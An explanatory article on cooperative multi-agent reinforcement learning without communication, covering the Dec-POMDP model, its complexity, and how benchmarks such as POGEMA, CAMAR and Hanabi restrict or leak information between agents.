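# Decentralised execution without communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what it tests and what it leaves out

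## What does it mean for agents to act on local observations without communicating?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn to act in the same environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In the cooperative case, the whole team receives a single reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) lists applications including planetary rovers, rescue teams, sensor networks and routers that pass packets through a communication network.

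In decentralised execution, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations and memory, with no controller deciding for the team. A local observation is what one agent perceives at one time step, such as the grid cells around it. The global state is the full description of the environment, including every agent's position and goal, which the agents do not see. "Without communication" means that the agents also have no channel for sending each other messages. Many benchmarks for cooperative agents impose both conditions. To know what such a benchmark measures, one needs to know exactly what these conditions rule out, which depends on the underlying model.

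### The model

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent sees the whole state and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent instead receives observations, which may be noisy or incomplete. In a Dec-POMDP, several agents each receive their own observations and choose their own actions.

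*A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the Dec-POMDP as a tuple (an ordered list) of nine elements. The right-hand column below gives each element for a task adapted from *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011), in which two robots on a grid cannot see each other and must meet as soon as possible.

| Element | Meaning | The two robots |
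|---|---|---|
| Agents, I | The finite set of decision-makers | Two robots |
| States, S | Every possible condition of the environment, with a probability for each starting state | The positions of both robots |
| Actions, Aᵢ | The choices open to agent i; one choice from each agent makes a joint action | Step in one of four directions, or stay |
| Transition function, T | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | A step succeeds with some probability; otherwise the robot stays where it was |
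| Reward function, R | The number the team receives for a joint action in a state | A small penalty for every step before they meet |
| Observations, Oᵢ | Everything agent i might perceive | The robot's own coordinates |
| Observation function, O | The probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to | Each robot reads its own coordinates correctly |
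| Horizon, H | The number of steps before the task ends | 50 steps, say |
| Discount factor, γ | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | 1, since the task is finite |

At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives its reward. An agent's history hᵢ consists of its actions and observations so far. Some researchers include only the observations and call this an observation history. A local policy πᵢ maps each possible history to an action, πᵢ(hᵢ) = aᵢ, or to probabilities over actions. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

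Only the definition of πᵢ's input prevents an agent from using other agents' information. Amato points out that the same nine elements also describe a team under central control, where the policy takes the histories of all agents and returns a joint action. So the permitted inputs to the policies, not the simulator alone, determine whether a task is decentralised.

Agents' policies use the whole observation history because a reactive policy, which uses only the current observation, can do arbitrarily worse than one with memory. In some problems, a reactive policy is good enough. It is nearly enough for the meeting robots, since Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each robot needs only the time in addition to its current position.

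### Learning and acting are separate questions

The Dec-POMDP restricts what agents may know while they act, but not what they may know while they learn, a distinction people often miss. Oliehoek and colleagues, who compute policies in advance from a full model, describe the usual arrangement, in which one program plans with access to everything and gives each agent its part. From then on, an agent knows only the joint policy and its own history. Goldman and Zilberstein give the practical reason, which is that whatever stops a cooperative team from sharing information during execution rarely applies beforehand.

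Amato sorts learning methods into three regimes:

- In centralised training and execution, one controller reads every agent's history and picks every agent's action, during training and afterwards.
- In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the training algorithm may use the global state, the other agents' policies or anything else at hand, but the policies it produces must run on local histories.
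- In decentralised training and execution, each agent learns from its own actions and observations and the team's reward, as it might have to if no simulator or training phase were available.

Agents trained by centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) act under the same limits as agents trained in a fully decentralised way. A team that does well on a benchmark without communication may therefore have been trained with access to every position and goal, using any of a large family of algorithms. Amato (2024) remarks in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that nobody seems to have defined CTDE formally. He traces the idea to the team decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s, where it was natural to solve the problem for the whole team and then give each member a part of the solution.

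### Two coins

A small game shows how much a team can gain by planning together and how much it can gain only by communicating. Agents A and B each toss a fair coin that only they can see. Each must guess how the other's coin landed, and the team wins only if both are right. In the model's terms, the state is the pair of coins, each agent observes half of it, and the horizon is one step.

If the two agents guess each other's coins at random, each is right half the time, independently of the other, and the team wins 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of its games. If they instead agree beforehand that each will name the side on its own coin, both are right when the coins match and both are wrong when they differ. Fair coins match half the time, so the team wins 1/2 of its games.

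The agreed rule wins with probability 1/2, and no rule can do better without communication. A's guess can depend only on A's coin and perhaps some random numbers, and B's coin is independent of all of these, so A is right with probability exactly 1/2. The team wins only if A and B are both right, so it cannot win more often than A is right.

Eldredge (2025), in *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing game*, proves the same bound for any number of players in a puzzle that is equivalent to this game when there are two players. Each player wears a hat that is black or white, decided by a coin toss, and must name its colour after seeing only the other players' hats. If ten players guess at random, all ten are right in one game in 1,024 on average. If each player assumes that the total number of white hats is even and answers accordingly, all ten are right in half of the games. Under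 either method, half of the guesses are right on average. The shared assumption gives no player any information about their own hat, but it makes the players all right or all wrong in the same game.

If each agent can send one message, "heads" or "tails", before it names a side, the team always wins. If only A reports its coin, B is always right but A is still right only half the time, so the team wins half the time. In this game, the agreement raises the team's chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2, and exchanging messages raises it from 1/2 to 1. A ban on messages during play removes only the second gain.

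The agreement is also arbitrary. "Name the opposite of your own coin" works just as well, since the team then wins whenever the coins differ. But if an agent that follows one rule is paired with an agent that follows the other, they never win, because the first needs the coins to match and the second needs them to differ. This is worse than guessing. A pattern that works only because the partners learned it together is called a convention. Learning agents form conventions through joint training rather than discussion.

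### Beliefs about teammates

An agent that is alone in a partially observable environment can keep a belief instead of its whole history. The belief gives the probability of each possible state, b(s) = Pr(s | b₀, h), where b₀ is the distribution over starting states and h is the history of everything the agent has done and perceived. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each new observation. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes this summary as lossless, meaning that an agent acting on its belief can do as well as one acting on the full history.

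This is no longer true for a member of a team. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows why with an example small enough to work through by hand. Two rescuers are looking for a victim, who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal, which points to the victim's door with probability 0.8, and then chooses a door. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and −20 if they split up.

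A rescuer that receives the signal "right" believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is behind the right door. If its partner follows the partner's own signal, going right is worth −0.4 on average and going left −13.6, so the rescuer should go right. If the partner always goes left, going right guarantees a split, worth −20, while going left is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 on average. The rescuer should then go left, even though it believes the victim is probably behind the right door. The best action changes with the partner's rule, although the rescuer's belief about the victim stays the same. When the partner follows its own signal, the best action also depends on that signal, which the rescuer has not seen.

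Garrido-Merchán then works out the best pair of rules. When the penalty is −20, both agents should ignore their signals and always enter the same door, for an average of 0. When it is −2, both should follow their signals, for an average of 5.36, compared with 6.0 for a central planner that sees both signals. The sensors are equally good in both versions. So agents that ignore their observations may be playing optimally, and one should check the penalty for miscoordination before calling this a failure to learn.

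Each agent therefore needs a joint probability distribution over the state and its teammates' histories. Its teammates need the same about it, and Oliehoek and colleagues note that if each agent models the others as modelling it, the beliefs nest without end. Knowing the teammates' policies in advance stops this regress, because each teammate's action then follows from its history by a known rule. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) says that an agent needs this knowledge to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that the exact update is intractable in large settings because it runs over all possible trajectories. For example, a partner with two possible observations per step has more than a million possible observation histories after 20 steps. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) lists this growth in possible histories as one reason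 the single-agent method does not carry over to teams. Instead of computing explicit beliefs, most practical systems give each agent a recurrent network, whose internal memory is a learned summary of the agent's history.

A silent team can be treated exactly as a single decision-maker that chooses a rule for each agent, where a rule lists what to do for every observation. The two coin players chose such rules together before looking at their coins. In a longer task, a fictitious coordinator who sees none of the private information can do the same at every step. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With one coin each, the two players have four rules apiece, which makes 16 pairs. For three agents, each with eight possible private observations and four actions, Garrido-Merchán counts about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for one step.

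### How hard the general problem is

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that no reformulation removes this difficulty in general. (The paper dates from 2000; later work usually cites the journal version of 2002.) They ask whether, given the full description of a Dec-POMDP, a finite horizon shorter than the number of states, and a target, any joint policy reaches the target on average. With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. The same problem is P-complete for an MDP, so polynomial-time algorithms can solve it, and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, which in practice means exponential time. Since P and NEXP are provably different, no polynomial-time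 algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

The number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent can face seven different histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies and the team has 128² = 16,384 joint policies. The team has about a billion joint policies over four steps and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ over five.

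The proof uses the problem of deciding whether an n-by-n grid can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which types may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues build a Dec-POMDP in which chance picks two cells of the grid, bit by bit, and shows one cell to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. The team loses a point if the two cells are the same and the tiles differ, if the cells are neighbours and the tiles do not fit, or if the corner cell gets the wrong tile. Neither agent knows the other's cell, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both policies encode the same complete, valid tiling. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the draw takes 40 steps, so a task with a short description requires the agents to agree on more than a million tiles. A central planner that saw both cells would only have to look up two tiles that fit.

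Bernstein and colleagues prove the same hardness result for three agents whose combined observations reveal the entire state, so dividing the information among the agents is enough to make the problem hard.

The theorem implies rather little about a particular benchmark, because it concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case over all Dec-POMDPs, and a benchmark is one task or a small family of tasks. Goldman and Zilberstein identify much easier families. If the agents' observations together reveal the state, and neither agent's movements or observations affect the other's, the problem is only NP-complete. If there is also a single goal state and all actions carry the same penalty, it is P-complete, because each agent can take its own shortest route. Robots that can block each other's way do not meet the independence condition. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing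 Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, make the general point that worst-case hardness need not mean practical difficulty, and they found that reactive policies matched policies with memory in more than half of 37 benchmark scenarios.

Settling for a near-optimal policy does not always make a Dec-POMDP easier to solve, since Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that approximating the optimum can be just as hard as finding it. But it takes experiments on a particular benchmark to show that it is difficult, or that agents had to reason about their teammates to succeed on it. Being a Dec-POMDP is not evidence of either.

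### What free communication would change

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, prove that the problem becomes easier when agents can pool their divided information. They assume that at every step each agent can send its entire observation to all the others without penalty, delay or error. No other way of communicating then does better than sharing everything, because agents that hear everything can work out what they would have known under any scheme that shares less, and can act exactly as they would have acted under it.

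If all agents share everything, they hold the same joint history. A single policy can then map it to a joint action, and each agent carries out its own part. This is a POMDP with one decision-maker, whose observation is the list of all the agents' observations and whose action is the list of all their actions. The complexity falls from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, or to P-complete if the combined observations determine the state, as they do with the two coins.

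Some difficulties remain even when agents share their observations. The agents may still be uncertain about the true state. If two rescuers both report "left", for example, they should assign a probability of only 0.94 to the victim being there. The number of joint actions also grows quickly with the number of agents, so ten agents with five moves each have nearly ten million combinations at every step. Finally, the agents still need to follow the same policy. If the rescuers' signals disagree, both doors are equally good, and the rescuers must break the tie in the same way.

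If messages are late or leave out part of what the sender saw, the agents again hold different information when they act. If sending messages can reduce the team's reward, Pynadath and Tambe show that the general problem is again NEXP-complete. Their "no communication" case excludes only explicit messages, so an agent that can see a teammate move may still learn something from the move.

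## Why do some benchmarks forbid agents from sharing goals or paths?

Free communication makes a team's problem easier, so a benchmark that forbids it is harder by design. One such benchmark is the Partially-Observable Grid Environment for Multiple Agents (POGEMA), which Skrynnik, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and Panov introduced in *POGEMA* (2022). In a longer paper, also titled *POGEMA*, Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2025) added sets of maps, new metrics and a comparison of methods.

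POGEMA poses the multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF) problem, in which many agents must reach their goals on a graph without colliding. Usually a central planner, a program that sees every position and goal, works out all the paths before any agent moves. In POGEMA, each agent chooses one step at a time from its local observation. *Partially-Observable Grid Environment for Multiple Agents*, the POGEMA package page, states, "No information sharing occurs between the agents."

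### What a POGEMA agent sees

The world is a grid of free and blocked cells. At each step, every agent either waits or moves one cell up, down, left or right, and all the moves happen at once. Before choosing, each agent receives a square view centred on itself and 2R + 1 cells wide, where R is a radius set by the user. The default radius in POGEMA's *Key Concepts* is 5, which gives a view of 11 by 11 cells.

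The view consists of three layers of that size, filled with zeros and ones:

- The obstacle layer has a 1 in every blocked cell.
- The agent layer has a 1 in every cell where another agent stands.
- The target layer has a 1 on the border of the square, in the direction of the agent's own goal. The agent therefore knows which way to go but not how far.

The agent layer contains only positions. An agent three cells to the left appears as a 1 whether it is about to cross the observer's path, has reached its goal or is stuck. The view does not include its goal or planned path. A single view also does not show which way it has been moving, although an observer with memory can compare successive views.

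Users can add layers to the observation, and many do. Nine of the ten methods with a learned component that Skrynnik and colleagues listed in 2025 use a full map of the obstacles, so in practice the hidden information mostly concerns the other agents. Some later methods add even the other agents' goals back to the observation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar format, in which each agent observes a neighbourhood of radius R and receives a coarse signal for the direction of its own target.

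### The reasons the designers give

The 2022 paper *POGEMA* presents its environment as a sandbox for challenging pathfinding problems under partial observability, and expresses the hope that it will help close the gap between planning and learning methods. Skrynnik and colleagues later link the growing interest in robotic applications to research on cooperative learning with minimal communication.

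*Learn to Follow* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the same group on one of its methods, gives a practical reason for agents not to communicate. It describes robots that deliver medicine in a hospital. Each robot probably has the floor plan, but its connection to the central controller may be intermittent. The controller may then have the wrong positions for some robots, so its plans may be invalid. *When to Switch* (Panov, Skrynnik and colleagues) likewise assumes that agents share neither goals nor intended actions.

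The hospital example justifies only part of the restriction. A robot that has lost its link to the controller might still be able to signal to another robot a few metres away, though *Learn to Follow* assumes that it cannot do so reliably. In the basic version of POGEMA, each agent has one goal from the start, so the robots could also exchange goals before they set out. The example better fits the "lifelong" version, which *Learn to Follow* studies. There, an agent receives a new goal whenever it reaches the old one, and no agent could have known that goal in advance.

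In 2025, Skrynnik and colleagues listed the benchmark's handling of communication among its limitations and recommended work on learned communication, so the designers don't treat the ban on communication as an ideal either.

### Other reasons for the rule

Another advantage of the rule is scale, though the designers do not give it as their motive. An agent with the default view receives 363 numbers per step, whether the team has ten members or a thousand. If each of 1,000 agents told all the others its goal, the team would need 999,000 message deliveries. But this is an argument only against telling everyone, and agents could instead tell just the neighbours they can see. Skrynnik and colleagues name lower cost as an advantage of decentralised solvers over central control, though in their tests a centralised planner, LaCAM, scaled best.

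A stronger reason, to my mind the strongest on technical grounds, would be that silence keeps the design of messages out of the score.

If agents can communicate, a result depends partly on what they send, how far it travels and how often they send it. *Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) measures how much the amount of shared information can vary between methods. On one 64-by-64 map, its method, IC-MAPF, solved every instance with up to 80 agents using fewer than 212 units of shared information, while another method, SCRIMP, used more than 6,000 and failed beyond 30 agents. Banning communication sets this amount to zero for every method. The same paper concludes that agents with no information about one another cannot resolve conflicts consistently, but that condition is stricter than POGEMA's, where agents can see their neighbours.

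The rule also matches what a robot's sensors provide. A camera or laser scanner can show where another robot is, but not where it is going.

Privacy is a separate reason for hiding routes, and it still allows agents to exchange messages. *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding* (Lev Lehman, Stern and Shani, 2026) considers fire departments, police and private security firms whose vehicles must avoid one another without revealing their movements. Each agent publishes k pairs of starts and goals, only one of which is real, and a planner finds collision-free paths for all of them. Nobody can use the messages to narrow an agent's position at any step to fewer than k cells. POGEMA's rule would not meet the paper's stricter standard, under which agents must also stay out of one another's sight.

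### Two agents in a corridor

Suppose a corridor is one cell wide and seven cells long, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, with an open room at each end. Agent A is in cell 1, heading for the right-hand room, and agent B is in cell 7, heading for the left-hand one. With an observation radius of 5, they cannot see each other, so both step forward. A is now in cell 2 and B in cell 6, and each sees another agent four cells ahead.

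Agent A cannot tell whether agent B is heading all the way through the corridor, has a goal inside it or will turn back, and B cannot tell what A will do either. If both carry on, they reach cells 3 and 5 and then both try to enter cell 4.

At this point POGEMA applies collision shielding, a layer outside the learned policy that blocks or replaces moves that would collide. POGEMA's *Collision Systems* describes three settings: both agents stay where they are, the agent with the higher index number moves while the other stays, or agents can overlap freely. The second setting is the default, so the environment breaks some ties that the agents have not. This does not help much here, because if B has the higher number, it enters cell 4 and stands face to face with A in cell 3, and neither can go forward.

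The corridor clears only if one agent backs out while the other keeps going. Suppose B turns round as soon as it sees A. It can step aside in the right-hand room, let A out, and be back in cell 7 nine steps after the start. A central planner that took over at the start could not get B back there sooner without delaying A. So being unable to communicate doesn't slow the agents here if they immediately choose different roles. They lose time when both advance or both retreat.

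If two agents blocking each other's way knew each other's goals, both could apply the same rule, such as that the agent with the shorter way back retreats, and use index numbers to settle ties. A convention such as "agents heading right go first" would also work without messages if both had learned it. But a convention cannot account for information that only one agent has. In *GameChat* (2025), two agents meet in a tight symmetric space, one on its way to a hospital and the other to a grocery store. They deadlock without communication, but when they can talk, they find out whose errand is more urgent and let that agent go first.

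Head-on meetings in a corridor are difficult even for a planner with full information. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) examines conflict-based search, which plans for each agent separately and then branches over ways to fix each collision. Without a special rule for corridors, the number of branches the search explores grows as 2ᵏ⁺¹ for a corridor of length k, or 2,048 for a length of 10.

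### What random waiting achieves

POGEMA's page on the A* baseline policy describes a baseline in which agents neither learn nor communicate. Each agent builds a map from the obstacles it has seen and plans its own route with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. If the agent is stuck or its path is blocked, it takes a random action.

Randomness helps because it makes identical agents behave differently without their learning anything about each other. Random waiting is the simplest case. Suppose two agents want the same free cell, and the shielding blocks both if they try to enter together. If both always try, neither ever moves. If each waits with probability 1/2 at every step, independently of the other, exactly one moves with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The tie then lasts two steps on average, and the chance that it lasts more than five is 1/32.

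In the corridor, one agent has to retreat for several steps while the other advances, because an agent that waits still blocks its cell. With A in cell 3 and B in cell 4, A needs three steps to get out. If both agents toss a new coin at every step to decide between advancing and retreating, the chance that A retreats three times while B advances three times is (1/4)³ = 1/64. If each tosses once and sticks to the result, they choose different roles with probability 1/2. Agents that randomise therefore do better here if they can remember what they decided.

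*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) calls random perturbation the easiest way to resolve a deadlock. Perturbation needs no central controller and works for many agents, but it makes their paths longer.

A baseline in which agents plan alone and sometimes move at random helps interpret the scores of learned policies. If this baseline does as well as a learned policy on a set of maps, the policy's success on those maps is not evidence that it anticipates its teammates.

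### What POGEMA rewards and measures

By default, an agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches its own goal and 0 otherwise. For methods with centralised training, users can choose a shared reward, which is the number of goals reached in a step divided by the number of agents. If 3 of 20 agents reach their goals in the same step, the shared reward is 0.15.

By default, POGEMA rewards each agent separately, so it is not strictly a Dec-POMDP, in which the whole team shares one reward. Skrynnik and colleagues classify the behaviour this reward induces as "mixed" rather than cooperative. In the corridor, B earns nothing for letting A through, and its only reason to back out is that it would otherwise be stuck too.

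The difficulty also depends on what happens to agents at their goals. According to POGEMA's *Environment Modes*, agents in the default mode disappear when they arrive, which removes much of the need to coordinate. In the classical mode, they stay and can block others, and the team succeeds only when all agents are on their goals at the same time.

POGEMA reports two success rates. The individual rate is the share of agents that reach their goals, and the cooperative rate is the share of episodes in which all agents do. If nine of ten agents arrive, the episode counts as 0.9 towards the individual rate and 0 towards the cooperative rate. The 2025 paper adds six scores. Three of them use the sum of costs, which is the total number of steps the agents take to reach their goals.

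| Score | Maps | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Random maps and mazes similar to the training maps | Lowest sum of costs by any method, divided by this method's; 0 if unsolved |
| Out-of-Distribution | Pieces of city maps, unlike the training maps | As for Performance |
| Cooperation | Sixteen hand-made 5-by-5 puzzles with two to four agents | As for Performance |
| Coordination | Random maps and mazes | 1 − collisions / (agents × episode length) |
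| Pathfinding | Large city maps with a single agent | Closeness of the path to the shortest one |
| Scalability | A warehouse with more and more agents | Growth in running time relative to growth in the number of agents |

The "Cooperation" score therefore measures speed on maps where the designers expect agents to need one another's help. If the best method needs 20 steps in total and another needs 80, the second scores 0.25. A team that finishes by waiting at random gets the same score as an equally fast team whose members work out each other's intentions.

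The "Coordination" score falls with each attempted collision, which the shielding turns into a wait. With 64 agents and 128 steps there are 8,192 chances to collide, so 1,000 attempts give a score of about 0.88, and a team that never moved would score 1. Attempts to walk into a wall also count, although they involve no other agent.

### CAMAR: the same restriction in continuous space

*CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2026) replaces the grid with a continuous plane on which agents move by applying forces. Each agent receives vectors to the nearest objects (obstacles or other agents) within its sensing window and a vector towards its own goal, but not other agents' goals or paths. Pshenitsyn and colleagues modelled these observations on LIDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

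The reward is more collective than POGEMA's default. An agent receives 0.5 for being at its goal and another 0.5 when all agents are at theirs. It loses 1 for a collision and gains a small amount for progress towards its goal.

CAMAR also has a "coordination" score with nearly the same formula, and its results confirm that the score is a poor measure of success. On random maps, the learning method MAPPO brought 83% of agents to their goals and ISAC only 11.5%, yet both scored 1.000 for coordination.

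One CAMAR task resembles the corridor example. Two agents must pass each other in a narrow corridor with a chamber in the middle that only the smaller one can enter, so their sizes determine who gives way. When the agents trained independently, success rose from 0.5 with one shared network to 0.7 with a separate network for each agent. With a centralised critic, a value estimate that uses all agents' observations during training, switching to separate networks lowered success from 0.5 to 0. The manoeuvre is evidently hard to learn even when only one agent can give way.

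Even with a much wider view, an agent may not know what the others intend. Flatland, a train-scheduling benchmark, offers an observation of the entire rail network that marks the other trains' targets. But as Flatland's *Provided Observations* points out, an agent cannot tell from these marks which train is going to which target.

### Hanabi: information at a price

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, restrict communication for a different reason. They propose the card game Hanabi as a test for AI because they think it requires players to reason about one another's beliefs and intentions. Unlimited talk would spoil the test, since players could tell each other what cards they hold.

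Two to five players work as a team, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on a stack, up to 25. On each turn, a player must do one of the following:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
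- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token, but the card may have been one that the team needed.
- **Play a card.** If it does not fit on a stack, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. A team that loses all three lives scores 0.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi: 8 from the initial tokens, 17 from tokens recovered by discarding and 4 from tokens recovered by completing stacks. The team wants to play 25 cards, and a player needs to know both the colour and the rank of a card to identify it fully. Hints alone cannot cover all the cards, so players must also draw conclusions from their teammates' choices. *VS-Bench* (2025) still uses the two-player version to test models that process both images and text.

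The two benchmarks also hide different information from agents. A POGEMA agent knows the direction of its own goal and can make progress towards it without learning anything from its teammates. A Hanabi player cannot see their own cards, but their teammates can, so players need to share information to do well.

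## What information still passes between agents when communication is forbidden?

Agents that cannot send messages may still learn about their teammates from their own observations, from what all agents received before the start, from how teammates move, and from how the simulator resolves conflicts. Pathfinding researchers have left different combinations of these channels open, yet they describe the resulting methods the same way, as working without communication.

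### Neighbours' goals in the observation

The 2022 paper *POGEMA* sets the strictest rule, letting agents see only their neighbours' positions. The designers deliberately left out the neighbours' goals and paths, and planned to add less restrictive observations later.

In *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018), each agent sees a 10-by-10 area in four layers of zeros and ones. Three layers show the obstacles, the other agents and the agent's own goal. The fourth shows the goals of all visible neighbours, with any goal outside the area marked on the border on that side. Sartoretti and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as implicit coordination without explicit communication. Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, count the layer of neighbours' goals as communication, and as the only kind PRIMAL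 has.

The disagreement is only about what "communication" means. PRIMAL agents don't decide to send anything, so they don't communicate explicitly. But the simulator copies neighbours' goals into each agent's observation at every step, and a goal is the kind of private information that a message would carry. If two PRIMAL agents met in the corridor described earlier, each would see that the other had to get past it to reach its goal, so one of them had to back out. Neither could tell from its observation which one should.

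MAPF-GPT has a still richer input. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024), in *MAPF-GPT*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to imitate a central planner from a billion pairs of observations and actions. They present it as acting without communication. Its input consists of 256 tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Of these, 121 cover an 11-by-11 view and give each cell's distance from the agent's own goal, relative to the cell where the agent stands. The others describe up to 13 agents, including the agent itself, with ten tokens each:

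- two for the agent's position
- two for its goal
- five for its last five actions
- one for the move it would prefer if nobody were in its way.

An agent with this input does not have to work out its neighbour's goal, but it still cannot be sure what the neighbour will do, because the neighbour may give way.

The 2025 paper *POGEMA* lists IQL, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, four of the general-purpose learning algorithms it compares, as using no communication. But in the one-shot tasks, where each agent has a single goal, their observations included the other agents' goals, though not which agent each goal belonged to. Anonymity hides little when few agents are in view. An agent that sees one neighbour and one goal knows whose goal it is, while four neighbours and four goals can be matched in 24 ways. Because the observations included these goals, their scores on these tasks do not show how well the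 algorithms perform with POGEMA's default observation.

The benefit of knowing other agents' goals is less clear. Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *Work Smarter Not Harder*, added an image of other agents' goals to the input of their policy and found no improvement. But their agents had no memory and could already exchange messages with up to five neighbours, so we can infer little from this result about how much goals help an agent that receives no messages.

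### Maps, and who knows what

Most of these methods also give each agent a complete map of the obstacles. The map contains nothing about the other agents, but it makes information about them more useful. An agent that has the map and knows a neighbour's goal can compute the neighbour's likely route. Without the goal, it can still tell whether the neighbour is in a dead end and must come back the same way.

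*Learn to Follow* (Skrynnik and colleagues) presents Follower, which plans each agent's long-term path by searching the map and uses a learned policy to handle conflicts along the way. Follower does not show agents their neighbours' goals. *Decentralized Monte Carlo Tree Search for Partially Observable Multi-agent Pathfinding* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2023) presents MATS-LP, which assumes that each agent has the complete map and knows the goal of every agent in view.

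Agents in the two "Switcher" methods, which alternate between planning and a learned policy, start without a map and build one from what they see. The 2025 paper *POGEMA* gives this as one reason for their mediocre results. This is plausible, but the methods also differ from Follower and MATS-LP in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the map.

In all of these settings, compared in the table, agents see the positions of the neighbours in view. The last row is LC-MAPF, by Vyaltsev and colleagues, which adds learned messages to an input much like MAPF-GPT's.

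| Setting | Neighbours' goals | Obstacle map | Other information about neighbours | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POGEMA's original observation | Hidden | Cells in view | None | None |
| Switchers | Hidden | Built from past views | None | None |
| Follower | Hidden | Complete | None | None |
| PRIMAL | Visible, without identities | Cells in view | None | None |
| IQL, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX in POGEMA's one-shot tasks (2025) | Visible, without identities | Complete | None | None |
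| MATS-LP | Visible for each neighbour | Complete | A model of how they choose moves | None |
| MAPF-GPT | Visible for each neighbour | Complete, through the distances to the goal | Last five actions and preferred next move | None |
| LC-MAPF | Visible for each neighbour | Complete, through the distances to the goal | Recent actions and preferred next move | Four rounds per step |

### Where a robot would get each item

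A simulator can fill in any of these columns at no cost. A robot has to get the information from somewhere.

An agent can sense a neighbour's position, and it can record the neighbour's last five moves if it has had the neighbour in view for five steps and can tell its neighbours apart. MAPF-GPT's input includes a neighbour's recent actions as soon as the neighbour comes into view, without requiring either condition, so it includes actions the observer could not have seen.

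A robot can load the obstacle map before it sets out and needs no connection afterwards, but the map becomes wrong if somebody moves a shelf.

No sensor can measure a goal. A robot could display its goal on a screen, but that would be a message in another form. A robot could also guess a neighbour's goal from the neighbour's movements, but the guess would be uncertain, whereas PRIMAL and MAPF-GPT are given the goal itself. So in practice the robot, or the system that assigns the goals, has to transmit them. This takes very little data, since the largest maps in MAPF-GPT's training set have 21 by 21 cells and nine bits are enough to name a goal on them. In the lifelong version, though, each robot would have to send every new goal while the others were moving. The receivers would also need to match each goal to a robot in view. Once a robot has a neighbour's goal and the map, it can compute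 the neighbour's preferred next move.

A system that transmits goals may be practical, but the hospital robots in *Learn to Follow* could not rely on one because their connection is intermittent. Results from agents that always see their neighbours' current goals do not show how such robots would perform.

### Predicting a neighbour from one's own policy

All ten methods with a learned component in the 2025 POGEMA comparison use parameter sharing, meaning all agents run the same neural network with the same weights. PRIMAL also trains one policy and copies it onto any number of agents. Shared weights carry no information about the current episode, but they give each agent an exact description of how its neighbours choose their actions, which it can use to update its beliefs about them.

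Unlike most methods, MATS-LP explicitly uses the copy for prediction. At every step, each agent builds a small model of its surroundings from the map, the neighbours in view and their goals, and treats all other free cells as empty. It then simulates possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique that explores the more promising sequences of actions in greater depth. A network with 161,000 parameters supplies the probabilities of the agent's own moves and its neighbours' moves. The search considers every possible move for the nearest neighbours, but only the most likely move for those further away.

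The prediction is approximate even though the agents are identical. Suppose two agents stand four cells apart in the same row, each with an 11-by-11 view. They share only 77 of the 121 cells each can see, so either may react to a third agent that the other cannot see. MATS-LP also predicts its neighbours' moves with the small network alone, although they are running searches of their own. The method depends on knowing the neighbours' goals. Without them, an agent could work out only what its neighbour would do if its goal were to the left, say, or to the right.

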